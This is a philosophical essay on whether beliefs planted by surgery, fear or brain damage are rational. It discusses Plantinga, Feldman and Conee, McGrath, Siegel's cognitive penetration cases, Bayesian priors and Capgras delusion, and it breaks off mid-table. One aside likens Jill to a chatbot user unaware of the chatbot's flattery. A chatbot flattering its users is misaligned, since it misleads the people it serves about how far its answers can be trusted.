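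Plantinga (1993), in *Reliabilism*, describes a man whose brain lesion gives him many beliefs, most of them wildly false. One of the true ones is that he has a brain lesion. He has no evidence for this and attributes his odd opinions to having an original mind. In one version, three experts from the Mayo Clinic have examined him and told him, mistakenly, that his brain is normal.

Plantinga first used the case against Fred Dretske, who held that people know something when the information that it is so causes them to believe it. Dretske's theory requires a signal that, together with what the person already knows, gives the fact a probability of 1. The lesion itself can be that signal, because it causes the belief, and the probability that the man has a lesion, given that he has one, is 1. The theory therefore implies that he knows he has a lesion, which is absurd. Plantinga then adapted the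 case to Goldman's reliabilism. If this rare kind of lesion always makes its victims believe they have a lesion, then that process is extremely reliable, and reliabilism implies that the belief is justified.

The belief is true in all three cases, because their inventors wanted to give it every advantage an externalist could ask for and then show that something was still missing. A planted falsehood lacks even those advantages, and one of Plantinga's cases comes closer to it. You have stolen his Frisian flag, and in revenge he hides a source of radiation in your dog. The radiation's only effect on you is to convince you that aliens have replaced the dog with a look-alike that gives off ultraviolet rays. Physicists tell you that the dog is normal, but you can't shake the belief.

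In a plainer example, Carl wakes from a minor operation certain that his neighbour is planning to burn down their building. The surgeon planted this conviction in his brain. It is false, Carl has no evidence for it, and until yesterday he thought the neighbour was pleasant.

### Evidence and the spontaneous belief

Feldman and Conee defend the best-known version of the evidence account in *Evidentialism* (1985). On their view, a person is justified in believing something, disbelieving it or suspending judgement if and only if that attitude fits the evidence the person has at the time. Carl's belief about the arson plot doesn't fit his evidence. Norman's belief about the President doesn't fit his evidence either, and the fact that a belief has popped into his head is no evidence that it is true.

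A reliabilist could ask what better evidence anyone has for an ordinary perceptual belief, such as that one is looking at a book, since we don't infer that from anything either. Feldman and Conee answer that we have the visual experience, whereas Norman has no conscious state to base his belief on. They think the two cases would differ even if clairvoyance came with images, because Norman has never checked his clairvoyance against anything. We have learned that when we seem to see a book there usually is one, because our senses agree with each other and because, when we were children, adults told us what we were looking at.

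Their point about experience seems right, but the case can be changed to avoid it. Suppose the surgeon had also planted a strong impression that the neighbour is dangerous, so that Carl not only believes this but it also seems true to him. Michael Huemer has defended the principle that if something seems true to people, they have some justification for believing it. On that principle, the surgeon has given Carl evidence, and Carl is now more like Vicki. On Feldman and Conee's view, an impression with no track record provides little evidence. Locke would have agreed, since he complained about zealots who treated the strength of their own assurance as proof. Carl's feeling of conviction differs from seeing a bench because it has no detail and nothing else in his experience supports it.

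Feldman and Conee separate this verdict from blame. They imagine a paranoid man whose uncontrollable desire for attention makes him believe, with no supporting evidence, that someone is spying on him. His belief is unjustified, but they say he doesn't deserve blame for it, because he can't control it. The same presumably goes for Carl on the morning after his operation.

### Reliability and proper function

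Reliabilists can easily explain why Carl's belief is unjustified, since surgeons who plant beliefs out of mischief will mostly plant false ones. Norman is the difficult case for them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes several of their replies.

Goldman tried to explain why people judge Norman's clairvoyant belief unjustified even though the story says that his clairvoyance works. He proposed that people keep mental lists of processes they consider reliable or unreliable, and that clairvoyance sounds like extra-sensory perception, which is on their list of unreliable ones. That may be why people reach this verdict, but it doesn't show whether the verdict is correct. Goldman also suggested, more briefly, that Norman's belief starts out justified but that he has a defeater for it, which undermines the justification.

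Jack Lyons argues that reliability is not enough to justify a belief that does not come from inference. The belief must also come from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints, as eyesight does. Lyons thinks readers assume that Norman got his power recently, from radioactive waste or a "neurosurgical prank". Carl's belief, like Norman's on that assumption, fails this test, and it would fail even if his surgeon were scrupulous and planted only facts from an encyclopedia. That result counts in Lyons's favour, because most people would hesitate to call the patients' beliefs reasonable, however reliable, if the patients had no idea where the beliefs came from.

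William Alston held that a belief that seems to come from nowhere is not justified, because justification requires grounds the person can identify fairly easily. He thought such a belief could still be knowledge if it was reliably formed, but he doubted that this ever happens.

Plantinga himself attributed the problem to a malfunction in the believer's faculties. On his view, called proper functionalism, a belief has "warrant" (his word for whatever turns a true belief into knowledge) only if the faculties that produce it are working properly, in accordance with their design. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism* explains that he used the lesion to argue that reliabilists have to add such a condition to their own theories. The malfunction doesn't imply that the victim is at fault, and Plantinga stresses that it can leave people with almost no warrant for their beliefs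 even when they do their intellectual duty perfectly.

Feldman replied with the story of Igor, a creature built by two scientists who forget to make him consider several examples before he generalizes. Igor jumps to conclusions until a brain lesion makes him look for more examples first. He now reasons well, but not as his makers designed him to, and Feldman sees no reason to think less of his beliefs because of that. This counts against the simplest version of the source account. If a malfunction were enough to make a belief irrational, Igor's careful generalizations would be irrational.

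### Does having a belief give a reason to keep it?

Epistemic conservatism suggests, more surprisingly, that it may be rational to keep a planted belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism* describes a family of such views, all of which discourage revising beliefs without good reason. McGrath (2007), in *Memory and epistemic conservatism*, defends the view that it is rational to keep a belief unless there are special reasons to give it up.

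McGrath's main argument is about memory. Suppose your six-year-old son once told you that Hannibal fought in the Third Punic War. This is false and you should have doubted it, but you believed it, and years later you have forgotten where you heard it. McGrath thinks it is now rational to keep the belief. You have also forgotten how you learned that there were three Punic Wars. If you ought to give up the belief about Hannibal, it is hard to see why you shouldn't give up that one too, since from your point of view you have no more reason to trust one than the other.

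Koons (2006) describes a more general argument by Lawrence Sklar, who held that we can only justify beliefs one at a time, relying on all the others that we are not questioning just then. Another, from the philosopher Ted Poston, is that beliefs can't support each other just by fitting together unless each already has some credibility, which comes from being believed. Syndicate's *Reason and Explanation*, a symposium on Poston's book, states the obvious objection. On this view, it seems that someone's reason for believing that the cat is on the mat could be that they believe it.

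A planted belief makes this objection vivid. Carl had no right on Monday to believe that his neighbour was an arsonist, but he has that right on Tuesday, and the only change is that a surgeon has planted the belief in him.

McGrath discusses a more ordinary version of the objection. A gambler concludes from a run of black that red is due. He had no right to form that belief, yet conservatism seems to make it rational for him to keep it. McGrath answers that special reasons against a belief can include defeaters the person hasn't noticed, provided he could put them together from what is already in his mind by a simple use of ordinary human abilities. The gambler remembers his reasoning and could see that it was bad, whereas in the Hannibal case the materials for the defeater are long gone. The abilities have to be ordinary because it took brilliance to see that one of the logician Gottlob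 Frege's axioms led to a contradiction. Without that restriction, Frege would have been irrational to believe the axiom even before Bertrand Russell pointed out the problem.

Carl has no bad reasoning to remember, but he remembers liking his neighbour on Monday and knows that all he has done since is go to hospital. Almost anyone could work out from this that something odd has happened, so McGrath's kind of conservatism need not protect the belief. It would protect a duller belief, such as that Hannibal fought in the Third Punic War. If the surgeon had planted that one, the patient would be in the same position as the forgetful parent and would be rational to keep it. This is less absurd than it sounds, because it would be strange to tell the patient to drop one belief about ancient history when nothing available to him distinguishes it from the rest.

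Feldman and Conee could say that the patient does have evidence, namely that most of his beliefs about history came from teachers and books. McGrath doubts that people have enough evidence of this sort to support everything it is rational for them to remember.

Conservatism has an awkward consequence in an example that McGrath credits to a referee. You have seen your sister's husband several times with a woman you don't know. You decide that he is having an affair, then take a pill that erases the memories but not the belief. According to conservatism, having the belief now gives you some right to keep it, although having it added nothing to your evidence before you took the pill. McGrath admits that this sounds wrong, but points out that you are no more rational than before and may have lost other things, such as knowledge.

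*Epistemic Conservatism and Bare Beliefs* argues that the fair way to evaluate conservatism is to imagine a "bare" belief, stripped of all personal memory and context. Holtrop replies in *Epistemic Conservatism beyond mere belief* that conservatives don't have to suppose that such beliefs exist, and that we should ask how well their view fits our intuitions about holding beliefs. Carl's conviction is about as bare as a belief gets, but he has a lifetime of other beliefs to compare it with. Even if conservatives are right that he has some reason to keep it, that reason is far too weak to justify certainty. McGrath thinks that when people know what their evidence is, holding the belief doesn't entitle them to any more confidence.

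### Noticing that there are no grounds

Suppose Carl now asks himself why he thinks his neighbour is an arsonist, and finds that he has no answer. If he stays as sure as before, he may now seem to have made a mistake in reasoning. The narrow form of the reasoning-failure account has its best chance of counting his belief as irrational here, because he has noticed that nothing he can think of supports it, and it would take little further reasoning to become less sure.

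But people can't be required to take that step whenever they can't say what supports a belief. Hardly anyone remembers how they learned the boiling point of water. Alston (1986) also argues in *Epistemic Circularity* that it may be impossible to show that even our basic sources of belief are reliable without relying on them. To check your claim that you see a goldfinch outside the window, I have to look for myself, look at a photograph, or ask someone who looked, all of which rely on sight. If lacking independent support were always a reason to give up a belief, we might have to stop trusting our eyes. Norman could say the same in defence of his clairvoyance. This defence helps Carl less, because only one of his beliefs is in question, and he could easily check it with the senses and memory he already trusts.

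Forgetting where one learned something extraordinary is also stranger than forgetting where one learned something dull. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that most people, asked whether they have ever danced with a film star, will say no, but asked whether they have ever driven more than seven miles behind a blue Chevrolet, they will say they don't know. They have no relevant memory in either case, but they would expect to remember the dance. Carl would likewise expect to remember discovering an arson plot. Suppose people who discover such plots forget how they did so only one time in a hundred. Then his blank memory is a hundred times more probable if the conviction came from nowhere than if he learned of the plot in the usual way. This is a good reason to distrust the belief, though it is not direct evidence that the neighbour is innocent.

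Whether Carl reasons badly depends on what he does next. He might tell himself that since he is so sure, he must once have had a good reason. That is a bad inference, so his belief is now irrational even on the narrow form. Or he might congratulate himself on having found out about the neighbour, and conclude that his hunches are trustworthy. Jonathan Vogel has a similar example, in which a driver called Roxanne "confirms" that her fuel gauge is accurate by reading it, believing what it shows, and noting that the two agree. Her check could never have shown the gauge to be wrong, so it gives her no reason to trust it. If Carl just thinks about something else, he has made no bad inference, and he is irrational only on the broad form, because he has ignored a defeater.

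Carl might also reason correctly. He finds no grounds for his belief, remembers that he liked the neighbour on Monday, and concludes that he ought not to believe in the plot. He is still certain of it because the implant keeps the conviction in place. No faulty reasoning produced or sustains this belief, yet Carl himself might well call it irrational.

This seems to be a counterexample to both forms of the reasoning-failure account. A defender could say that Carl's conviction isn't a belief but something more like a song stuck in his head. That is hard to accept if he has moved his family out of the building. Or the defender could say that Carl hasn't finished reasoning until his beliefs change to match his conclusion. But then a fault in an electronic device counts as a fault in Carl's reasoning, and the account is no longer very different from the evidence account. The coherence account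 does better, since Carl's certainty conflicts with his own view that he shouldn't have it. On the evidence account, though, the belief was irrational from the moment he woke up, before he could reflect, and that seems the more natural verdict.

### Which starting points are allowed?

Not everyone agrees that Carl's starting point is open to criticism. Subjective Bayesians, such as Bruno de Finetti and L. J. Savage, held that any coherent prior is permissible, as long as people then revise it by Bayes' rule. They argued for requiring coherence on the ground that people with incoherent credences will accept sets of bets that are certain to lose them money. A coherent person who is nearly certain of something false may also lose a lot of money, but only because of what the world turns out to be like.

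Suppose the implant gives Carl odds of about a million to one that his neighbour is planning a fire. As with Locke's madman, three independent signs, each a thousand times more probable if there is no plot (the neighbour installs smoke alarms, say), would bring his odds down to about 1 to 1,000. Subjective Bayesians can cite such cases to defend their view, since evidence corrects extreme priors and, under fairly general conditions, people who start far apart will eventually agree.

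This reply has several problems. Carl may act before the evidence arrives. The calculation also assumes that the signs are independent, and he can have a prior on which they are not. Suppose he thinks that if there is a plot, there is one chance in a hundred that the neighbour is a brilliant actor who will always do whatever an innocent man would do. Good behaviour is no evidence against a plot by such an actor, so the signs can reduce Carl's odds on a plot by a factor of about a hundred at most. The odds fall to about 10,000 to 1 and stay there, even after a thousand such signs. His credences are coherent, and he has followed Bayes' rule throughout.

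If the implant gives him a credence of exactly 1, his odds never change, like those of the madman who starts out certain that he is a king. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed that people should reserve credences of 0 and 1 for matters of logic. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken. The rule is sensible, but coherence doesn't require it, and it still allows odds of a million to one or a trillion to one. It also fits badly with the usual way of applying Bayes' rule, which gives a credence of 1 to whatever a person has just learned from observation. Richard Jeffrey devised a more general rule that avoids this by letting evidence remain uncertain.

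Few people who say they are certain have a credence of 1. Someone with a credence of 1 would stake his house on the belief to win a penny. If Carl wouldn't take that bet, his credence is below 1, and hearing enough smoke alarms may change his mind.

Most philosophers who reject the subjective view think there are further limits on reasonable priors, but it is difficult to say what they are. One old proposal is to spread credence evenly over the possibilities, but the result depends on how one describes them. If a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, spreading credence evenly over lengths gives a probability of 1/2 that the next cube's side is no longer than half a metre, while spreading it evenly over volumes gives 1/8. This is a good objection to the idea that there is always a single correct prior. It is a weak objection to the claim that Carl's prior is wrong, because we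 can tell that the probability that a pleasant neighbour is an arsonist isn't 0.999999 without knowing exactly what it is.

Subjective Bayesians may have a way to criticize Carl after all. Suppose that on Monday his odds on a plot were 1 to a million. Overnight they rose by a factor of a trillion, though he had learned nothing relevant. It would normally take four independent pieces of evidence, each favoring a plot by a thousand to one, to raise them that much. If Bayes' rule requires people's credences always to match their original prior, updated on everything they have learned since, then Carl has been breaking the rule since he woke up. If it only requires them to respond correctly to new evidence from wherever they are now, he hasn't broken it. The stricter reading gives the better verdict on Carl, but it oddly implies that someone born with the same conviction, who had the same evidence,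 would be beyond criticism.

David Christensen would question why Carl should defer at all to the opinions he held on Monday. In an example that McGrath discusses, you are at a party with an expert on fish, and you own a device that finds a disagreement between you about fish and replaces your belief with hers. Christensen thinks that you should switch it on because nobody should give their own opinions special weight just because they are theirs. He takes this to count against both conservatism and the standard Bayesian rule. McGrath replies that switching on the device is an action, like asking the expert a question, and can be sensible even though you don't yet have a reason to doubt any particular belief about fish.

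### Surgeon, hypnotist or chance

The device at the party also plants beliefs without evidence or argument, and nobody would think its owner foolish for trusting them afterwards. She knows that they came from an expert. So planting as such isn't what is wrong with Carl's belief. What he lacks is any reason to think that the source is a good one, and he would lack it whether the conviction came from a surgeon, a hypnotist or a stray blood clot. (Learning that a drug had caused it would be a different matter, because that gives him a new reason for doubt.)

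The cause can still matter in another way. Imagine that Carl's neighbour really had been buying petrol and boasting about fires, that Carl knew all this, and that a hypnotist then made him believe in the plot by suggestion alone. Feldman and Conee would say that the belief is justified, because it fits his evidence, but not "well-founded", because he doesn't hold it on the basis of that evidence. They discuss Hilary Kornblith's example of Alfred, who has a good argument for something but believes it because he likes the sound of the sentence. The part of the source account that seems worth keeping is that a belief has a defect if the person's evidence plays no part in sustaining it. But the defect is the same whether a hypnotist or an accident caused the belief.

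If Carl hurts someone, a surgeon who planted the conviction on purpose is to blame for much of it, whereas nobody is to blame for a blood clot. But this doesn't mean Carl is less to blame after surgery than after a clot. That depends on what he could notice and control, which could be exactly the same in both cases.

### Acting at once and acting later

Suppose that within a minute of getting home, Carl hears his neighbour on the stairs, thinks the man is carrying petrol, and knocks him down. Trying to stop the man makes sense given what Carl believes, but not given his evidence. It is hard to blame Carl much, because he had no part in acquiring the belief, and stopping to examine his reasons would look reckless to someone certain that a fire is about to start.

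If Carl does it a week later, his excuse is weaker. McGrath remarks that people can be to blame for having a belief because they were careless yesterday, but not for keeping it today if they no longer remember the carelessness. Carl could be in the opposite position, not to blame for acquiring the belief but to blame for keeping it. He has had seven days to ask himself where it came from, talk to his wife, and watch his neighbour fit smoke alarms. If he never gave it a thought, he is now culpably ignorant, even though the surgeon planted the belief.

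If the implant also prevents Carl from questioning the belief, a week gives him no opportunity to reconsider it, and he is exempt from blame in Littlejohn's sense, at least for keeping the belief. If he questions it properly and it doesn't go away, he isn't to blame for still having it. But he then knows that he is certain of something he has no grounds for, and he can take that into account when he decides what to do.

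The case is hardest when his credence is exactly 1 and he sees nothing odd about that. From his point of view, he has no reason to investigate, because he expects that nothing he could find would change his mind. Saying that he should have checked means asking him to do something he would consider a waste of time. But he is certain only about what the neighbour is planning, which leaves open how best to stop him, so he could have called the fire brigade.

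## Seeing anger because one fears it: Jill and Jack

Carl's conviction came from a surgeon, but in an example from the philosopher Susanna Siegel, a woman named Jill is misled by her own mind. Jill fears, without good reason, that Jack is angry with her. When they meet, his expression is neutral, but her fear makes his face look angry to her. Unaware of this effect, she believes what she sees and becomes surer that he is angry.

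The case is puzzling because Jill's fear changes how Jack's face looks to her. As Siegel writes in *(Ir)rational perception*, Jill "can just believe her eyes". If she instead saw a neutral face and decided that Jack must be hiding his fury, she would be jumping to a conclusion.

Philosophers call this influence cognitive penetration. A belief, fear, wish or mood changes the experience itself, even though the person looks at the same thing in the same conditions and attends to the same parts of it. Siegel (2011), in *Cognitive Penetrability and Perceptual Justification*, excludes cases where an attitude only affects where someone looks, as when a cyclist looks away from a dead squirrel. Her other examples include a vain performer to whom neutral faces in the audience look pleased, and early microscope users who believed that sperm cells contained tiny embryos and claimed to see them there.

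Siegel is bothered that Jill seems to move in a circle. Jill already suspected that Jack was angry, the suspicion made him look angry to her, and this appearance now persuades her she was right. Siegel compares this to a gossip circle, in which Jill tells Jack a rumour, he believes it but forgets where he heard it, and he later repeats it to her. Jill would be silly to count him as a second source.

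Suppose Jill's credence that Jack is angry is 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. She assumes that people look angry to her nine times as often when they are angry as when they aren't. When Jack looks angry to her, her odds should then become 9 to 4, a credence of about 0.69. But because of her fear, he would have looked angry to her whether or not he was. The true likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and seeing him gave her no evidence of his anger. Much like the chatbot user who doesn't know about flattery, she updates correctly on a false belief about her source.

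### Phenomenal conservatism

Huemer's principle about how things seem is called phenomenal conservatism. It helped Carl when the surgeon planted an impression as well as a belief. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Penetrability of Perception and Epistemic Justification* states the principle, a seeming gives prima facie justification, which stands unless there is a defeater. On this view, the seeming is enough by itself, so the person doesn't first need a reason to trust their eyes.

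Under the principle, Jill is justified in believing that Jack is angry, because he looks angry to her and she knows of nothing that casts doubt on this. The origin of her experience doesn't affect her justification, just as the demon doesn't affect Vicki's.

Huemer defends this with an example. Someone opens a fridge and seems to see a box of eggs and a gun. Cognitive penetration produced the experience of the gun but not of the eggs, and nothing about the experience reveals this. If the person believed the eggs were there but refused to believe the gun was, and could give no reason for the difference, that would be obviously irrational. Huemer concludes that the person ought to believe both are there. The argument assumes that people can be unjustified only if they could in principle explain why, which Siegel and others dispute. Still, it is hard to say what Jill ought to do instead. If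 she trusted her eyes about everything in the room except Jack's face, and could give no reason for the exception, her distrust would seem arbitrary.

However, the principle has the uncomfortable result that Jill is justified in believing that Jack is angry once she has seen him. Before that she ought to have suspended judgement, and all that has happened since is that an unreasonable fear has affected her vision. McGrath (2012), in *Siegel and the impact for epistemological internalism*, grants that one certainly wants to call such beliefs defective in some way.

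A conservative could answer that Jill does have a defeater, because she can notice that Jack looks just as she feared he would. Siegel replies that if matching an expectation were enough to cast doubt on an experience, we could hardly ever trust what we see. Her example is waking up expecting to be in her own house and seeing that she is. Jill would have a defeater if she knew that her fear had produced the match and that the fear was baseless, but she need not know either.

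Another conservative reply compares Jill's fear to a knock on the head that makes someone see a red cube. If the knock can give that person a reason to believe there is a cube, Jill's fear can give her a reason to believe Jack is angry. Siegel objects that the comparison fails in many cases, since we hold people responsible for vanity and muddled thinking in a way that we don't for knocks on the head. This seems right about vanity, but it concerns responsibility, and Siegel herself later argues that a person can be irrational without being to blame.

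### Two gold prospectors

Peter Markie's example of two friends looking for gold raises the same problem for phenomenal conservatism without any circularity. One is an expert who started by deliberately applying a list of rules for identifying gold and, after long practice, could just see that a nugget was gold. The other is a novice who badly wants to find some. A nugget in a pan looks like gold to both of them, to the expert because of his skill and to the novice because of his craving. According to phenomenal conservatism, they have the same prima facie justification, but the expert's belief seems much better.

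It isn't always bad for the mind to affect perception. A radiologist's training may let her see a tumour in an X-ray that looks like grey blur to an untrained viewer. Anyone who objects to Jill's experience therefore has to explain what is wrong with the influence of her fear that isn't wrong with the influence of the radiologist's training.

Jack Lyons has developed a simple reliabilist explanation, on which training makes the expert more sensitive to what is in the pan, while craving makes the novice less sensitive. This is plausible, but Chris Tucker points out the awkward consequence that the novice's belief would be justified if his wishes usually happened to come true, because his wishful seeing would then be reliable.

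Huemer and others say that the novice lacks knowledge but not justification. Markie replies by supposing that a demon deceives both friends. Neither then knows anything about the nugget, but the novice still seems worse off than the expert. Tucker agrees, and suggests that the novice's belief is justified but he is to blame for having his experience. To show that someone can be to blame for an experience and still have a justified belief, Tucker imagines a man called Weirdo, who begs a demon to deceive him and erase his memory of asking. Weirdo has only himself to blame, but once the deception begins, his beliefs about his surroundings seem as justified as Vicki's.

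That is a good argument for separating blame from justification. It is less convincing as an explanation of the novice's case, because he never asked anyone to deceive him and may not be able to help wanting gold.

### How an experience could be irrational

Siegel's own answer, developed in her 2017 book *The Rationality of Perception*, is more radical. In her replies to critics of the book, she describes the argument as having two steps. She first argues that Jill's experience gives her less reason to believe that Jack is angry than the same experience would have given her if fear had not shaped it. She calls this the Downgrade Thesis. On this view, the experience offers less support from the start, rather than offering good support that a defeater then cancels.

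Siegel then argues that inference can explain the loss. If someone infers a belief from an unjustified assumption, the new belief can't give much support to anything else. Jill's experience would be weak for the same reason if it were the conclusion of a bad inference. She sketches in her contribution to a *Symposium on The Rationality of Perception* how this might happen. Jill takes in Jack's blank stare, combines it with background assumptions that link such stares to anger, and concludes that he is angry. Unusually, her conclusion is an experience of his face looking angry instead of a belief.

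The conclusions of inferences can be rational or irrational. So if experiences can be conclusions of inferences, they too can be rational or irrational, and Jill's is irrational.

Siegel aims to show that nothing about inference or experience prevents an experience from being inferred. Critics often read her as arguing that bad inference best explains what has gone wrong, but she says it would be premature to argue that before philosophers understand how an experience could be inferred at all.

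The proposal would rescue the reasoning-failure account. On the narrow form of that account, Jill seemed to have made no error, since nothing is wrong with believing that a man who looks angry is angry. If Siegel is right, Jill did make an inferential error, but she made it before Jack looked angry to her. The account would also let us condemn Jill without condemning Vicki. Siegel says that experiences caused by a demon bypass the victim's reasoning, so they don't count against her. The same should go for the impression Carl's surgeon planted and for experiences distorted by a brain injury.

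Defenders of the account could now claim to find a hidden inference wherever they needed one, even in Locke's madman. Siegel does exclude some cases. In an example of Lyons's, a baseless belief that there are snakes about makes someone watch the ground and so notice more real snakes. The belief only directs her attention, and Siegel denies that she infers what she sees from it. Siegel also distinguishes inference from habits built up by reward, such as a rat's learned route through a maze. But she offers these contrasts instead of a definition, so it is hard to tell whether Jill's fear affects what she sees through inference or in some other way.

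### Is the inference Jill's own?

Ori Beck objects that even if inferences produce our experiences, we don't draw those inferences ourselves. At most, some subsystem in the brain does. If so, the inference doesn't reflect on Jill's rationality, any more than her digestion does.

In *Reply to Ori Beck*, Siegel answers that people draw most of their inferences without deliberating. A man in a post office queue watches the clerk serve the customer ahead of him and concludes that the clerk is kind. He may be unable to say what gave him that idea, but the inference is still his. Siegel sees no reason why he couldn't arrive at an experience in the same way.

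She is right that inference doesn't require deliberation. But the man would normally become less sure that the clerk was kind if he learned that her manager had been standing behind her, whereas Jack's face may still look angry to Jill after he convinces her that he isn't. Siegel answers this kind of worry by saying that some delusional beliefs don't yield to deliberation either, yet we can still assess them as rational or irrational. That weakens the objection but doesn't quite remove it, because what makes those beliefs so troubling is that they don't respond as beliefs usually do.

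Huemer's phenomenal conservatism suggests a deeper difference. A belief must be justified before it can justify anything else, but an experience can justify beliefs without being justified itself. Pautz (2018), in *The Arationality of Perception*, uses this difference to argue against comparing Jill's case to circular reasoning. Jill goes from her belief to an experience and then back to the belief, and the experience is a new source of reasons even if her own attitudes produced it.

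Experiences also seem to be subject to very few rules. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to people who know they are equal. Nobody is irrational for seeing the lines as unequal while believing that they are equal, though it would be irrational to believe both. Siegel agrees that contradictory experiences need not be irrational, but thinks that some rules of rationality could apply to experiences even if others don't. Experiences might not have to be coherent with beliefs or each other, and still be open to criticism for how they were formed.

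One of Pautz's objections uses a case in which Jill's prejudice makes Jack's neutral face look angry to her. While she stares at it, an evil scientist takes over producing her experience and keeps it exactly as it was. Her prejudice no longer produces the experience, so on Siegel's view her belief that the face looks furious goes from irrational to rational at that moment, although she has learned nothing and notices no change. Pautz finds this plainly false. He thinks Jill's belief was rational throughout but did not amount to knowledge.

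Siegel replies that such examples leave out the social facts that ought to guide our judgement. In 1973 the New York police officer Thomas Shea shot dead a ten-year-old black boy, Clifford Glover, and said that the boy had been reaching for a gun. Nobody found one, and Shea was acquitted. Siegel thinks that people who protest at such acquittals should be no less angry if they learn that the officer hallucinated the danger because of his prejudice. She says it matters little whether a racist myth affects what someone believes or what he sees.

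The protesters' anger seems reasonable either way. But Pautz could accept this, because one can condemn the prejudice and the shooting without denying that a person who sees what looks like a gun has some reason to believe it is one. The case supports criticizing the man more than it supports criticizing the step from his experience to his belief.

### Faulting Jill without faulting her experience

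Grad (2024), in *Extending The Realm of Reason*, agrees that something is wrong with Jill's kind of belief but denies that experiences can be rational or irrational. He argues that Siegel's theory needs only the claim that experiences vary in their power to support beliefs. It doesn't follow that experiences have a rational standing of their own.

On Grad's view, an accurate experience makes people aware of the facts and so gives them a conclusive reason for belief. A distorted experience doesn't give them such a reason, even if it feels exactly the same. Still, it is usually sensible to go by how things look, because when all goes well they are as they look. Jill's belief is therefore minimally rational but not well founded. This makes her much like anyone who falls for an illusion, and only her baseless fear sets her apart. Many people will find that natural, since the fear was unreasonable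 before she saw Jack.

Chudnoff, in *Experience and Epistemic Structure*, thinks the example is ambiguous. Jack's eyes and mouth might look ordinary to Jill even though he looks angry, or his eyes might seem to slant and his mouth to turn down. In the first version, Chudnoff agrees that her experience doesn't justify her belief, but not because of where the experience came from. Her experience shows her his features and merely adds that he is angry, much as we take a dog behind a post to have a middle that we can't see. She would need some reason to think that a man with those features was angry, and she has none. In the second version, she seems to see an angry expression, and Chudnoff thinks she is justified in believing that Jack's features are as they look.

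The distinction helps to explain why people disagree about Jill. Someone who pictures a blank face with an air of menace will probably side with Siegel, while someone who pictures a vivid scowl will probably side with Huemer. It also suggests that Jill's case supports the source account less than it first appeared to, because in the version where her belief seems worst, the problem may be what the experience shows her rather than what caused it.

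### Does fear really change what people see?

Siegel's core cases are imaginary. That doesn't matter for the argument against phenomenal conservatism, which is supposed to hold for every possible experience and so would be refuted by a single possible counterexample. It matters more for the claim that human perception can be irrational. In a review of *The Rationality of Perception*, Stokes describes a nervous speaker who seems to see boredom all over the audience. Stokes argues that whether the speaker should distrust their eyes depends on whether anxiety changed what they saw or only how they interpreted it. Even if a creature could infer its experiences, little follows about what we should believe.

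One of Siegel's cases is close to a real experiment, which the psychologist Keith Payne published in 2001. In her version, a man glimpses a black face and then a pair of pliers, which look to him like a gun. In Payne's experiment, participants saw a black or a white face for a fifth of a second, then briefly saw a gun or a hand tool, and pressed a key to say which object it was. When they could take their time, they identified guns faster after a black face than after a white one. When they had to answer within half a second, they mistook tools for guns more often after a black face.

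This shows that the faces biased the answers, but a wrong answer could come from seeing a gun, from guessing, or from pressing a key too soon. In a 2005 follow-up, Payne and two colleagues let participants answer again without time pressure after each hurried response. The racial bias disappeared from the second answers, although the participants had not seen the object again. If the pliers had looked like a gun to them, the participants would have had little reason to change their answers. So the bias in these experiments seems to come mostly from hurried judgement or response, and Siegel adds the change in perception to her version by stipulation.

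Studies of colour give better evidence for a change in perception. Thorsten Hansen and colleagues reported in 2006 that people who adjusted a picture of a banana until it looked grey made it slightly blue, as though a truly grey banana looked a little yellow to them. But some researchers think that knowledge about bananas affects only people's judgement of the colour. The psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl argued in 2016 that there was no good evidence that thought changes perception, though many commentators on their paper disagreed.

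If they are right, a real Jill would see a neutral face and misjudge it, and the reasoning-failure account could explain why her belief is irrational without relying on Siegel. The account faces a problem only if fear does change how faces look, but without an inference. Jill would then have no good reason for her fear, but she would have made no faulty step between seeing Jack's face and believing that he was angry.

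### Blaming Jill

Siegel and Tucker give almost opposite verdicts on cases like Jill's. Tucker thinks such a person can be justified and still blameworthy. Siegel thinks Jill is irrational but that we can't really blame her for trusting her eyes. She points out that someone may do their best on a logic puzzle and still reason badly, and that there would be no point in blaming them.

Suppose Jack's face looks angry to Jill, and she tells their manager that he is hostile and gets him taken off a project. Complaining makes sense given what she saw, and she is hardly to blame for believing her eyes at that moment. If she is to blame, it would have to be for something she did earlier, such as holding on to a suspicion after a friend had shown her it was groundless, or for something she failed to do, such as asking Jack whether he was angry before she went to the manager.

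## Brain damage: the belief that one's wife has been replaced

Jill is invented, and psychologists disagree about whether fear can change how a face looks. There is better evidence that brain damage can change how it feels to see a familiar face. After a stroke or a head injury, a few people become convinced that an impostor has replaced their wife, husband or parent, though they agree that the impostor looks just the same. Psychiatrists call this Capgras delusion, after Joseph Capgras, who, with a colleague, described a case in 1923. It also occurs in psychosis without any known injury.

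Hirstein and Ramachandran (1997), in *Capgras syndrome*, describe a 30-year-old Brazilian man, DS, who had spent three weeks in a coma after a traffic accident. Over the next year he made a remarkable recovery, and they found him alert and fairly intelligent. But he thought his father was an impostor, and he believed the same, less firmly, about his mother. "He's a nice guy, but he isn't my father," he told them. When they asked why the man would pretend to be his father, DS said this surprised him too, and suggested that his real father might have hired the man to look after him. On the telephone he accepted both parents as his own.

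DS's father once told him that he was the real father and had sent the impostor away to China. DS seemed to accept this, but a week later he said that the impostor had come back.

### The missing response

Seeing a familiar face normally makes people sweat slightly, which makes their skin conduct electricity better. The autonomic nervous system controls this response, which is involuntary. Some people with prosopagnosia, who can't recognise faces, still sweat more at familiar ones. In 1990 the psychologists Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young proposed that Capgras delusion is the mirror image of this condition. As Young explained to The Psychologist, the patient sees his wife and recognises her, "but she doesn't feel like your wife". If that is right, Capgras patients should recognise familiar faces without sweating more at them.

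Hirstein and Ramachandran tested this by showing DS photographs of relatives and famous people mixed with those of strangers, each for two seconds. They tested him three times over six weeks and also tested six college students. The table gives the average size of the skin response in microsiemens, a unit of electrical conductance.

| | Familiar faces | Unfamiliar faces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DS, session 1 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
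| DS, session 2 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DS, session 3 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Students (lowest and highest individual averages) | 0.19 to 0.76 | 0.03 to 0.27 |

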